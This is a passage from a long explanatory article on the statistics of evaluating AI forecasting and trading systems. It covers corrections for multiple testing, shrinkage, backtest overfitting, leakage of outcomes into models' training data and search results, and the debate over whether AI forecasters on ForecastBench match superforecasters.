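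A hurdle of 3 is easy to apply and would exclude Chen and Pu's stock-picking AI, whose alpha had a t-statistic of 2.46. But it provides limited protection. An unskilled strategy has a 0.27% chance of a t-statistic beyond 3 in either direction, so the chance of at least one false discovery is 5% after 19 independent tests and 57% after 316. *Can a search hold its own bar?* describes an AI system for designing investment strategies that uses a fixed hurdle of 3, however many candidates it has tried. A fixed hurdle is better suited to published claims, where the number of attempts is unknown, than to an automated search that can count its attempts.

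### Shrinkage: estimating how good the winner is

Someone choosing an AI system usually wants to know whether it has any skill and how much better it is than the others. Shrinkage estimates the size of the advantage by moving each result toward the group average, and moving it further when luck accounts for more of the differences between results.

The James–Stein method keeps a fraction

1 − (N − 2) × (variance due to luck) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

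of the winner's lead over the average, or none of it if this is negative. The table compares two groups of 100 strategies, each with one year of data and an average ratio of zero. Luck alone should give a spread of 1.

| | Spread of 1, best ratio 2 | Spread of 2, best ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deflated ratio, using the observed spread | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Deflated ratio, using the spread from luck alone | 0.30 | 0.99 |
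| Fraction of the lead kept | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Shrunken estimate of the best ratio | 0.02 | 3.8 |

In the first group, luck can account for all the variation, so the best strategy is probably no better than the rest. In the second, the variance is 4 and luck accounts for only 1, so the best strategy almost certainly has skill, but the standard deflated ratio does not show it. A Sharpe ratio of 5 is rare in markets, but on a leaderboard of AI systems, real differences can easily cause more of the variation than luck does. In the Chatbot Arena example from Singh and colleagues, real differences accounted for about 91% of the variation.

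In *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, Pav (2026) ran 60,000 simulations to compare such methods. In each one, a team tested between 10 and 2,500 strategies and kept the best. Pav then checked how well each method ranked the teams' choices by true quality. The rank correlations imply that James–Stein shrinkage would pick the better of two teams' strategies about 79% of the time, compared with about 73% for subtracting the expected maximum and 58% for comparing the raw best ratios. Shrinkage is therefore a good way to compare an AI company that tried 100 versions with one that tried five.

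Shrinkage isn't always the best method. If one strategy is excellent and the other 99 are poor, it pulls the excellent one too far toward the rest. When strategies are very highly correlated, picking the best introduces almost no bias, and Pav recommends not adjusting the winner's ratio. High correlation reduces only the selection bias, though, and the whole group may still have had a lucky year.

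### When earlier evidence should change the discount

The group average is a sensible starting point when nothing else distinguishes the winner, but better evidence should change that starting point. Suppose a new model reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, with a standard error of 4 points. The developer's other models average 70%, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points. Luck and real differences between models therefore contribute equal variation, so the estimate for the new model is 75%, halfway between 70% and 80%.

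Now suppose that accuracy has risen steadily with each release, and that before the test this trend predicted 79% for the new model, give or take 2 points. The weight on the test score is now 2² / (2² + 4²), or 0.2, and the estimate is 79.2%. The discount is much smaller because the trend had already made a score near 80% likely. A surprising score would still need a large discount, from 88% to about 81%, for example.

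The share of passing results that are false depends on how common skill is among the strategies tested. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, accounts for this in its Bayesian version of the false discovery rate. Suppose a test passes 80% of skilled strategies and 5% of unskilled ones. If one strategy in ten has skill, 1,000 tests will produce 80 true discoveries and 45 false ones, so 36% of the discoveries are false. If half the strategies have skill, only 6% of the discoveries are false.

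Bailey and López de Prado argue that competition makes trading strategies that really work rare, and that most of them soon stop working. AI models have improved at many tasks from one release to the next, so a discount designed for fund managers would be too harsh for a new model that does slightly better than the last one, unless the task is trading. But the trend justifies a smaller discount only if the earlier results were fair. If every earlier score was the best of many prompts, the trend is inflated too.

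### How much real skill do strict corrections discard?

Every correction for luck also makes real skill harder to detect. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and ten years of data has a 94% chance of passing a one-sided test at 95% confidence if it is the only one tested. If it is one of 100 strategies, a Bonferroni correction lowers that chance to 45%. The chance is only about 16% if the researcher instead uses the deflated Sharpe ratio with a cutoff of 0.95 and compares the strategy with the best result expected from luck alone.

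Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, tried to estimate how many funds in a group were skilled instead of requiring each one to pass a strict test. If a fund has zero alpha, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Funds with real alpha, good or bad, tend to have low p-values. Nearly all the p-values above 0.5 should therefore come from funds with zero alpha, and doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 estimates the total number of zero-alpha funds.

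Suppose 400 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.5. The method estimates that 800 have zero alpha. At a two-sided 10% level, about 80 of those will look significant by luck, and about 40 of the 80 will have positive alphas. If 60 funds have significant positive alphas, about 40 are lucky and 20 are skilled. The method doesn't identify which 20 are skilled, but a Bonferroni correction might have left none of the 60 significant.

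Although the method was designed to avoid discarding skilled funds, it estimated that only 0.6% of 2,076 US stock funds had positive alpha after fees from 1975 to 2006. About 75% had zero alpha and 24% had negative alpha.

Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou objected in 2019 that the method undercounts skilled funds. A fund with a modest real alpha often has a high p-value because its returns are noisy. If its true alpha is 2% a year and the standard error is also 2%, its p-value will be above 0.5 about 33% of the time, compared with 50% for a fund with zero alpha. The method doubles the share of p-values above 0.5 to estimate the share of funds with zero alpha, so it counts about 65% of these funds as having none. In their simulations based on real funds, it also misclassified 65% of funds with alphas of 2% or −2%.

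Barras and colleagues replied that other reasonable assumptions reduced the error, and that extending the data to 2018 cut it to 32%. The objection still matters for AI because many AI track records are short. If a test yields no discoveries from a few weeks of results, it may have been too weak to find any.

### Applying the discount to an AI leaderboard

The same procedure works for AI systems scored by accuracy or Brier score. A system's lead over the experts replaces its Sharpe ratio, and the lead's standard error comes from the score differences on individual questions. The lead is the system's score minus the experts' score for accuracy, and the experts' score minus the system's score for Brier scores.

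Suppose 50 AI systems and a group of experts forecast the same 400 independent questions. If the difference between a system's Brier score and the experts' has a standard deviation of 0.1 per question, each system's average lead has a standard error of 0.1 / √400, or 0.005. If all 50 systems were exactly as good as the experts, and their leads were independent, the best would still appear to lead by about 0.011 on average, which is a little over two standard errors. With 527 systems, the number of entries on ForecastBench's leaderboard, the best would appear to lead by about 3.1 standard errors on average.

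Suppose the best of the 50 has a lead of 0.015, or three standard errors. Tested alone, it has a one-sided p-value of 0.00135. The Bonferroni correction raises that to 0.07, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The equivalent of the deflated Sharpe ratio is Φ[(0.015 − 0.011) / 0.005], or about 0.77.

But the leads aren't independent, because every system faces the same questions and the same experts. If the experts were unlucky on these questions, all 50 systems look better. A version of the reality check accounts for this. It subtracts each system's average lead from its lead on each question, draws 400 questions at random with repeats, using the same draw for every system, and records the best average lead. Repeating this several thousand times shows how often luck alone produces a lead of 0.015. The method should draw questions about the same event as a group. It also works for accuracy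 scores close to 100%, where the normal approximation is poor.

The right correction also depends on how many of the 50 systems could plausibly have won. If the average system trails the experts by 0.02, most systems would have needed extraordinary luck to take first place. With only ten serious contenders, the Bonferroni p-value would be about 0.01 instead of 0.07. But a researcher who decides how many systems to count after seeing the scores could easily choose the number that gives the desired answer. Hansen's test avoids this by applying a fixed rule for discounting weak entries.

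Shrinkage estimates the lead itself. If the 50 leads average −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.013, luck accounts for about 15% of their variance. The best system is 0.035 above the average, and shrinkage keeps about 85% of that, or 0.030. Its estimated lead over the experts is therefore about 0.010, two thirds of its lead on the leaderboard.

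## Separate backtests from live results

Correcting for luck doesn't help if a system had access to the outcomes before answering. In a live test, a system gives its answers before the outcomes exist. In a backtest, researchers run it on events whose outcomes they already know. Overfitting and leakage are common faults in backtests. Overfitting occurs when a developer tunes a system to chance patterns in past data that won't recur. Leakage occurs when information about the outcome reaches the system before it answers.

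### Fitting the past

Bailey and colleagues tried 8,800 trading rules on random prices. The best rule was pure overfitting, since those prices had no pattern to find. On real prices, the best rule from such a search fits any lasting pattern, but it also fits chance movements in the period searched. Its profits are therefore usually higher on the data used to choose it (in-sample) than on other data (out-of-sample).

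The standard safeguard is a holdout, data that the researcher sets aside and uses only for the final test. A holdout loses its value with repeated use, because an unskilled strategy will eventually pass by luck. Researchers may also already know what happened in the holdout period. Someone who designs a strategy today using prices up to 2019 still remembers the crash of March 2020. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who avoided this problem by presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results on the next six months of data.

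In 2017 the same four researchers published a way to estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, which is the chance that the strategy with the best in-sample result will do worse than the median strategy out of sample. An analyst cuts the record into an even number of equal blocks, picks the best strategy on half of them, and checks how it ranks on the other half. The analyst repeats this for every possible choice of half the blocks, which gives 12,870 splits when there are 16 blocks. The estimate is the share of splits in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median on the other half.

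The table gives invented returns for four strategies over four blocks.

| Strategy | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 5% | −5% | −4% |
| B | −3% | −4% | 5% | 6% |
| C | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| D | 0% | 1% | −1% | 0% |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four. For simplicity, we add up the returns instead of calculating Sharpe ratios. Strategy A wins on blocks 1 and 2 with 11%, but comes last on blocks 3 and 4 with −9%. Strategy B wins on blocks 3 and 4 with 11%, but comes last on blocks 1 and 2 with −7%. In the remaining four splits, strategy C wins on both the chosen blocks and the other two. The estimated probability of overfitting is therefore 2/6, or 33%.

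If none of the strategies had any skill and their returns were independent from block to block, the estimate would average 50%, because winning on one half of the data would not make a strategy more likely to do well on the other. A low estimate means the ranking is stable, but the winner could still lose money if every other strategy loses more. The method needs the returns of every strategy tried, including those the developer abandoned.

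This test can't detect leakage either, because a strategy that uses future data does well in every block. Zhang (2026) notes in *Hard to Fool* that the strategy Gencay planted, which used future prices, also passed.

### How language models learn the answers early

A language model may have read during training about an event it is asked to predict. Researchers try to avoid this by testing a model only on events after its stated training cutoff, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers publish these dates as a guide for users and don't guarantee them. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November when given a prompt stating that its cutoff was November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing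 a visit.

Search is harder to control. Publishers update articles without changing the date, so a search engine's date filter lets later news through. When Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January to September 2024, one result had a January date but mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Even unedited old articles can leak information, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with Covid-19.

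The choice of questions can also give away the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the question has already been resolved can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, were trivial for this kind of reason.

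Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 had resolved before any of the models' stated cutoffs, and the rest resolved after all of them. The models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the models' training data contains so much news about elections and wars.

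The newer questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff but before DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had the better Brier score, 0.136 against 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, with 0.23 against 0.21. DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions therefore probably came from having some of the answers in its training data.

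Reading a model's reasoning won't reliably reveal this. Models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events in their explanations, yet the instruction left a larger gap for them than for the other models. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which software splits the reasoning into separate claims and keeps only those it can verify were known at the time. This should remove explicit references to later events, but it may not stop a model from remembering an outcome and then finding old facts to support it.

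### Two backtests of forecasting

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine, built on GPT-4o. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported that the bot was 87.7% accurate (±1.4 points) on 177 past Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and other research, gives the Brier scores.

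| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine, original forecasts | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 |
| FiveThirtyNine, recalibrated | 0.0934 |

The bot beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, a formula that makes every forecast more or less extreme. The crowd's forecasts were not scaled. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* suggests asking whether the bot would still win if they were. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts and declares a conflict of interest, but the objection is sound. The bot's lead after scaling is also tiny. If the difference in Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 per question, the standard error on 177 questions is 0.0075, about four times the lead.

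The AI researcher Danny Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 newer questions. It scored 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141, according to a post quoted in the discussion of *AI forecasting bots incoming*. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could name the Speaker of the US House elected in late October 2023, the subject of one question in the Metaculus data. Another participant in the discussion searched for one of the bot's example questions, about an Israeli attack on Iran, and limited the results to before October 2023. The first result was dated 2022 but included news from April 2024. Halawi's test was informal, but a gap of 0.054 over 324 questions is too large to be luck. The original result is therefore poor evidence that the bot could match the crowd on new questions.

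Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) took much more care over leakage in *AIA Forecaster*. In their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, several AI agents research a question separately. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements between the agents and runs further searches to settle them. Platt scaling then makes the forecast more extreme, changing 70% to about 81%, for example.

| Test | Questions | AIA Forecaster | Comparator | p-value |
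|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set | 498 | 0.108 | Superforecasters, 0.111 | 0.15 |
| ForecastBench, updated set | 602 | 0.110 | Superforecasters, 0.115 | 0.09 |
| Past prediction markets | 1,610 | 0.126 | Market prices, 0.111 | 0.06 |
| Live prediction markets | 64 | 0.100 | Market prices, 0.111 | Not significant |

Alur and colleagues also recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts, but their own system still scored better, even with the setting that helped the superforecasters most. Recalibration therefore doesn't explain the system's small lead on ForecastBench, though luck could.

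To look for leakage, they had a language model check the search results and estimated that about 1.65% revealed something from after the question's date. One search about a company's shares, limited to July 2024, returned the price from July 2025 because the page had a live price display. As a harsh test, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more suspicious results. This worsened the score of a simpler version of the system by 0.0007, about a fifth of the full system's lead over superforecasters. The language model missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample of the results.

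Leakage can inflate one model's score much more than another's. When Alur and colleagues tried different models on the market questions, OpenAI's OSS-120b scored 0.108, better than the market. They found that 17% of its news searches had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions, and called its performance "a mirage". A backtest can therefore rank models wrongly even if they all get the same questions and search tools, because some exploit leaks better than others.

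The live test rules out leakage, since nobody knew the outcomes when the system answered. But Alur and colleagues say that 64 markets are too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. The test also compared the system with market prices, so even a larger test wouldn't have shown that the system matches superforecasters. The best evidence for that claim is still a backtest, and live forecasting tournaments are a better way to settle it.

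### Two backtests of trading

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from recognising past market data. They tested ten models on the 300 large Chinese companies in the CSI 300 index, from January 2024 to April 2026. Each model saw prices and trading volumes, but with code names instead of company names and numbered days instead of dates. To check whether this worked, they asked ten models to identify the company and date from the same data. The best one included the right company in its top five guesses only 10% of the time, and none identified both the company and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time.

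The table gives each model's result. The last column gives the estimated number of percentage points that came from choosing particular shares, after removing the effects of the general market and of broad styles such as buying shares that have recently risen.

| Model | Total return | From choosing shares |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | −4.7 |
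| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | −7.4 |
| *CSI 300 index* | *36.9%* | |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −77.8 |

Someone reporting only Qwen's result could truthfully write that an AI had more than doubled the market's return. But the ten models averaged 32.6%, slightly less than the index. Only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from choosing shares, and its gain was close to zero. The four models at the bottom traded far more than the five that beat the index. The market and style effects could reflect skill if a model chose its style because it expected that style to do well, but one period isn't enough to distinguish that from luck.

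Hiding company names changed the models' stated reasons more than their returns. With real names visible, Step-3.5-Flash called one company a "liquor leader" and mentioned a jump in a chipmaker's share price on a date that its data did not reveal. With code names, it discussed only price patterns. In shorter tests, its median return was −2.1% with real names and −1.8% with code names, so remembering companies did not help it make money there.

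Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found a similar lack of skill in US markets. In 91 runs of six models, none had a significant alpha. Repeat runs also count as attempts, because two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

Edwards's stock-picking "crowd", the 100 investor roles played by one language model, met a stricter statistical threshold, a t-statistic of 3. QuantPedia reports that the crowd's annual excess return was 9.65% after adjusting for six common sources of return, with a t-statistic of 3.27.

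Even so, Edwards attributes the excess mainly to large technology shares, because the six adjustments did not fully remove the effect of concentrating on them. The test began after the model's stated cutoff, so leakage is a less likely explanation. Edwards concludes that the test needs to be repeated in other market conditions.

### A holdout that opens once

Zhang built a system that lets a language model search for trading strategies but makes misleading results hard to produce. The model can't write its own test or change the data. It fills in a short form with its proposed rule and its reasons, and fixed software tests the rule.

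Before a search begins, the software records the rules for passing, the trading costs, and the number of attempts allowed. It divides the data by date into discovery, validation and holdout periods. The model can test many ideas on the discovery data, but the software rejects near-copies of earlier ones, so the count of attempts reflects distinct ideas. At most three candidates go on to validation. A strategy has to pass every check, including making a profit after costs and staying profitable if costs rise, so a high average can't make up for failing one of them.

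The software adds every proposal, refusal, crash and result to a log. Each entry contains a code calculated from the one before it, so the codes no longer match if someone deletes or changes an old entry. The software opens the holdout only when a person explicitly tells it to. Before reading the data, it permanently records that the holdout has been used, so there is no second try even if the program then crashes.

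The thirteenth run of one search produced a rule for selling one-day insurance against falls in QQQ, a fund that tracks large US technology companies and others on the Nasdaq exchange. The seller collects a fee and pays out, up to a fixed limit, if the fund falls far enough that day. The rule was to sell this insurance on Mondays and Tuesdays when the fee was more than 10% of the limit.

| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
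|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to February 2026 | February to August 2026 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Average profit, as a share of the limit | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

The strategy passed eight of the nine holdout checks and made a small profit overall, but it lost money in one half of the period, and Zhang rejected it. Someone who had stopped after validation would have reported a Sharpe ratio above 3 on data that the search hadn't used.

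A trader needs evidence that a strategy works, and the holdout provided hardly any, though it doesn't prove that the strategy was worthless. If these are annual ratios, six months of data give a standard error of about 1.4, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −2.5 to 3.0. Bad luck may have contributed to the fall, just as good luck probably contributed to the earlier results.

Two results held up out of about two dozen searches. First, shares with an unusually large proportion of their trading away from public exchanges tended to do worse over the next 1, 5 and 20 trading days. This held in every calendar year from 2021 to 2026, with t-statistics between −3.1 and −5.8. Second, on days when the whole market crashed, the shares that fell most tended to rebound. That finding came from a search that set out to test whether large price moves would continue, so it needs testing on new data more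 than the first does. Zhang presents both as research findings, not ready-made trading strategies.

Some of the failures suggest simple checks for other researchers. In a test of 232 rules for trading funds, all four that passed the discovery stage relied on the fund's movement over the previous 20 days. Some bought after a rise and others after a fall, so the rules were probably profitable only because the funds were rising. In another search, the only one of 138 ideas to pass used trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict.

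Zhang wrote both the software and the paper, and readers have to ask for the full records of most searches. Some searches also covered only a few weeks of data, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Locking the holdout file doesn't remove what a language model has already learned in training, so a holdout is reliable only if its data come from after that training.

### Why use backtests at all

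A backtest can produce results in an afternoon that would take years to collect in a live test. For example, matching the 498 questions that Alur and colleagues took from ForecastBench would take ten seasons of the Metaculus Cup. By then, the system would be long out of date. Developers also need to compare many versions while building a system, and they can't wait months after every change.

Backtests have sometimes predicted live results. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes Foresight-32B, a forecasting model that scored 0.179 in a backtest with a strict cutoff, compared with 0.211 for a much larger model. It later reached first place in the sports section of ProphetArena, a live forecasting contest. The review also counts the AIA Forecaster's live test as a success. But these are selected examples, and according to the review, developers who don't use backtests have also stayed competitive.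 Measuring how well backtests predict live rank would require both scores for every system in a contest, including the ones that did badly.

For now, a backtest is most useful for choosing which version to test live. It can also support a public claim of superhuman performance if the developer has good answers to the following questions.

1. Did every event happen after the model's release? This is safer than relying on the stated cutoff. If there are too few such events, Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff.
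2. Did the system search a saved collection of old articles, or today's web with a date filter? If it used a filter, someone should have checked a sample of results by hand for each model.
3. Would people really have asked these questions at the time, and could every possible answer have been known by the date of the test? One dataset built from later news reports asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.
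4. Could the system see the forecasts it was trying to beat? On ForecastBench's prediction-market questions, seeing the market price improved the AIA Forecaster's Brier score from 0.085 to 0.075.
5. Did both sides have information from the same date, and did they get the same recalibration?
6. How many versions, prompts and repeat runs did the developer try, and what were all their results?
7. For trading, how much of the return remains after costs and after removing the effects of the market and of common styles? Does the opposite rule also make money?
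8. Did the developer fix the passing conditions before opening the holdout, and how many times has anyone used it?
9. Is a live test under way, and will it be large enough? The AIA Forecaster led market prices by 0.011 on its 64 live markets. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per question, an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size would take about 660 independent questions.

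## Compare AI forecasters with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench and Metaculus both test AI systems on events that haven't happened yet and compare the results with those of outstanding human forecasters. ForecastBench compares current AI systems with superforecasters who answered different questions in 2024. Metaculus gives its bots and professionals the same questions within a few days of each other.

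### The parity claim

ForecastBench contains dataset questions and market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from templates, using regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives the final probability.

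The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind entry. Under the usual normal approximation, Cassi trailed the superforecasters by about 0.2 standard errors and the Google DeepMind entry by about 1.1.

Cassi was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because many call for judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions favour anyone who can look up a lot of figures quickly, and 17 AI entries already ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions.

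The institute cautioned that its statistical method for comparing the superforecasters' 2024 predictions with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable with time, and that rankings may change as more events happen. Many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the institute regards the results as better evidence of parity than of an AI lead.

### Why finding no difference does not show parity

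Parity means performance equal to the comparator's within a stated margin. The institute's announcement gives no margin, so its p-values show only that the tests found no clear gap. A small test can easily miss a real gap, as in the earlier example of 100 scans. If "not significantly worse" counted as parity, developers could most easily claim parity by running short tests.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person claiming parity. It starts by assuming that the gap is at least m, a margin the researcher fixes before seeing the results. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the AI is worse by m or more, and one of the hypothesis that it is better by m or more. The researcher can claim parity within m only after rejecting both hypotheses. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between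 −m and m.

A non-inferiority test is enough for someone who only wants to rule out the AI being worse by m or more.

If the two sides are truly equal, an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test requires

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (d/m)²

independent questions, where d is the standard deviation of the difference per question. With d = 0.1 and a margin of 0.01, the gap that FutureSearch calls substantial, that is about 856 questions. A margin of 0.02 needs only 214, so the choice of margin matters a great deal, and anyone who chooses it after seeing the data can make almost any result look like parity.

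### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim about a week later. Good Judgment has a financial interest in showing that superforecasters are better than AI, because it sells their predictions to governments, charities and companies, but some of its objections are sound.

The superforecasters in the ForecastBench comparison made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and Good Judgment points to randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. ForecastBench uses the superforecasters' median forecast, which cancels some individual errors but doesn't replace learning from each other's arguments. ForecastBench could therefore show that an AI matches superforecasters working separately, but not that it matches them working as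 they usually do.

Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgement about unusual events. The institute's own examples include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports databases help a lot with the first question, and climate records help a lot with the second.

Good Judgment's earlier post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes a forecaster's warning that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." New AI systems enter every two weeks, while the human score stays fixed. This risk matters more for a claim that the top system has overtaken the superforecasters than for a claim that several systems are close to them.

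The most serious objection is that the AI systems see market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, so it may have mostly repeated them. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system in that test only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers.

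Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but this example is weak evidence because raising a forecast from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 if the event happens, and gives the worst possible score if it doesn't.

Good Judgment has since published its own comparison, *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), which reported a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters on 16 races and 0.101 for Polymarket's prices, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. In Iowa, superforecasters gave the winning Democrat 52% and Polymarket gave 43%. That race alone accounts for (0.57² − 0.48²) / 16, or 0.006, of the 0.015 gap. Most of the rest comes from Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, where superforecasters were also more confident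 in Democrats who won. These four races are close to a single bet that Democrats would do better than the market expected. The comparison is also not direct evidence about AI, since Polymarket's prices come from its traders.

### What the market questions measure

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a study by a pseudonymous forum author, examines the problem of market prices using 423,396 forecasts on resolved questions. It reports that each market question comes with a price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The superforecasters had these prices too, and one explained a forecast by writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Showing prices therefore didn't give the AI systems an advantage over the humans, but it does let a forecaster get a good score by copying the market price.

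ForecastBench scores market questions by subtracting the market's Brier score, based on the price on the day forecasts are due, from the forecaster's. Zero means the forecaster was as accurate as that price, and a negative score means more accurate. ForecastBench then converts the result to the 100-point scale that Harford described. As a reference point, Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by copying the price.

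| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the market price, ForecastBench's own models did little better than someone who always answers 50%. They improved when they were given the price, but would have scored higher by copying it exactly. Cassi and the superforecasters both scored about five points more than they would have by copying the price.

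Scores from different months aren't comparable, because they depend on how hard the whole pool of questions is. The pool became harder between April and August, so the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 even though their forecasts and their lead over the market hadn't changed. Someone who compared the superforecasters' April score with Cassi's August score would wrongly conclude that the humans were well ahead.

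Dominus then tested all 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, by repeatedly redrawing each entry's questions at random. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without correction, Cassi beat the market by 0.0220 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 (p = 0.017).

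The 442 figure makes the AI systems look worse than they are. The test compares these entries with the due-date price, which reflects ten more days of news than the price they were shown, although Dominus describes them as losing to the older price. The older price is worse by about 0.008 on average, so an entry that copied it could be among the 442. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored higher than copying the older price would have, but Dominus didn't test whether their leads were significant. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right comparison because entrants can use tools, and an entrant with web search could look up that price.

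Dominus argues that the results for Cassi and the superforecasters need no correction, because other people had singled them out in July. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human benchmark in advance, but less so for Cassi, which attracted attention by reaching the top of the same leaderboard. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them had an advantage over the market and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would get a p-value of 0.004 or lower is 1 − 0.996⁹⁰, or about 30%. Cassi may well be better than the market, but its result isn't strong evidence of that.

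The comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters is even less certain, because the human result rests on only 57 resolved market questions. In the overall ForecastBench score, those 57 carry as much weight as the humans' 521 dataset questions. Cassi's lead on market questions is 0.0047. Dominus's intervals imply standard errors of about 0.009 for each side, and the two sides answered different questions, so the standard error of the gap is

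√(0.0089² + 0.0086²) ≈ 0.012.

The 90% interval for the difference runs from a 0.016 lead for the superforecasters to a 0.025 lead for Cassi, so these questions can't show that the two are within 0.01 of each other. The uncertainty in the human score alone is about 0.014 either side, so the interval would still be too wide even with a million more answers from Cassi.

Using different questions could also bias the comparison. Dominus found that forecasters do better against the market when its price is close to 50%, so whichever side had more of those questions could look better than it should. But adjusting for the mix of questions that the superforecasters faced barely changed their lead over the market, from 0.0173 to 0.0179. A change in the markets would be harder to correct for. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, the AI systems were measured against a more accurate market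 than the superforecasters were, and the comparison understates the AI systems' performance.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have been published by early December. If AI and human forecasters were equally accurate and answered the same 250 market questions, the number in a normal round, the test would have an 80% chance of showing that their scores differ by less than about 0.019. This assumes independent questions and a standard deviation of 0.1. Good Judgment objects that the results of another one-off round would also go out of date. It would prefer a continuing contest with regular updates and questions from real decision makers. If forecasters could confer, this contest would also address its objection about teamwork.

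### Metaculus's bots and professionals

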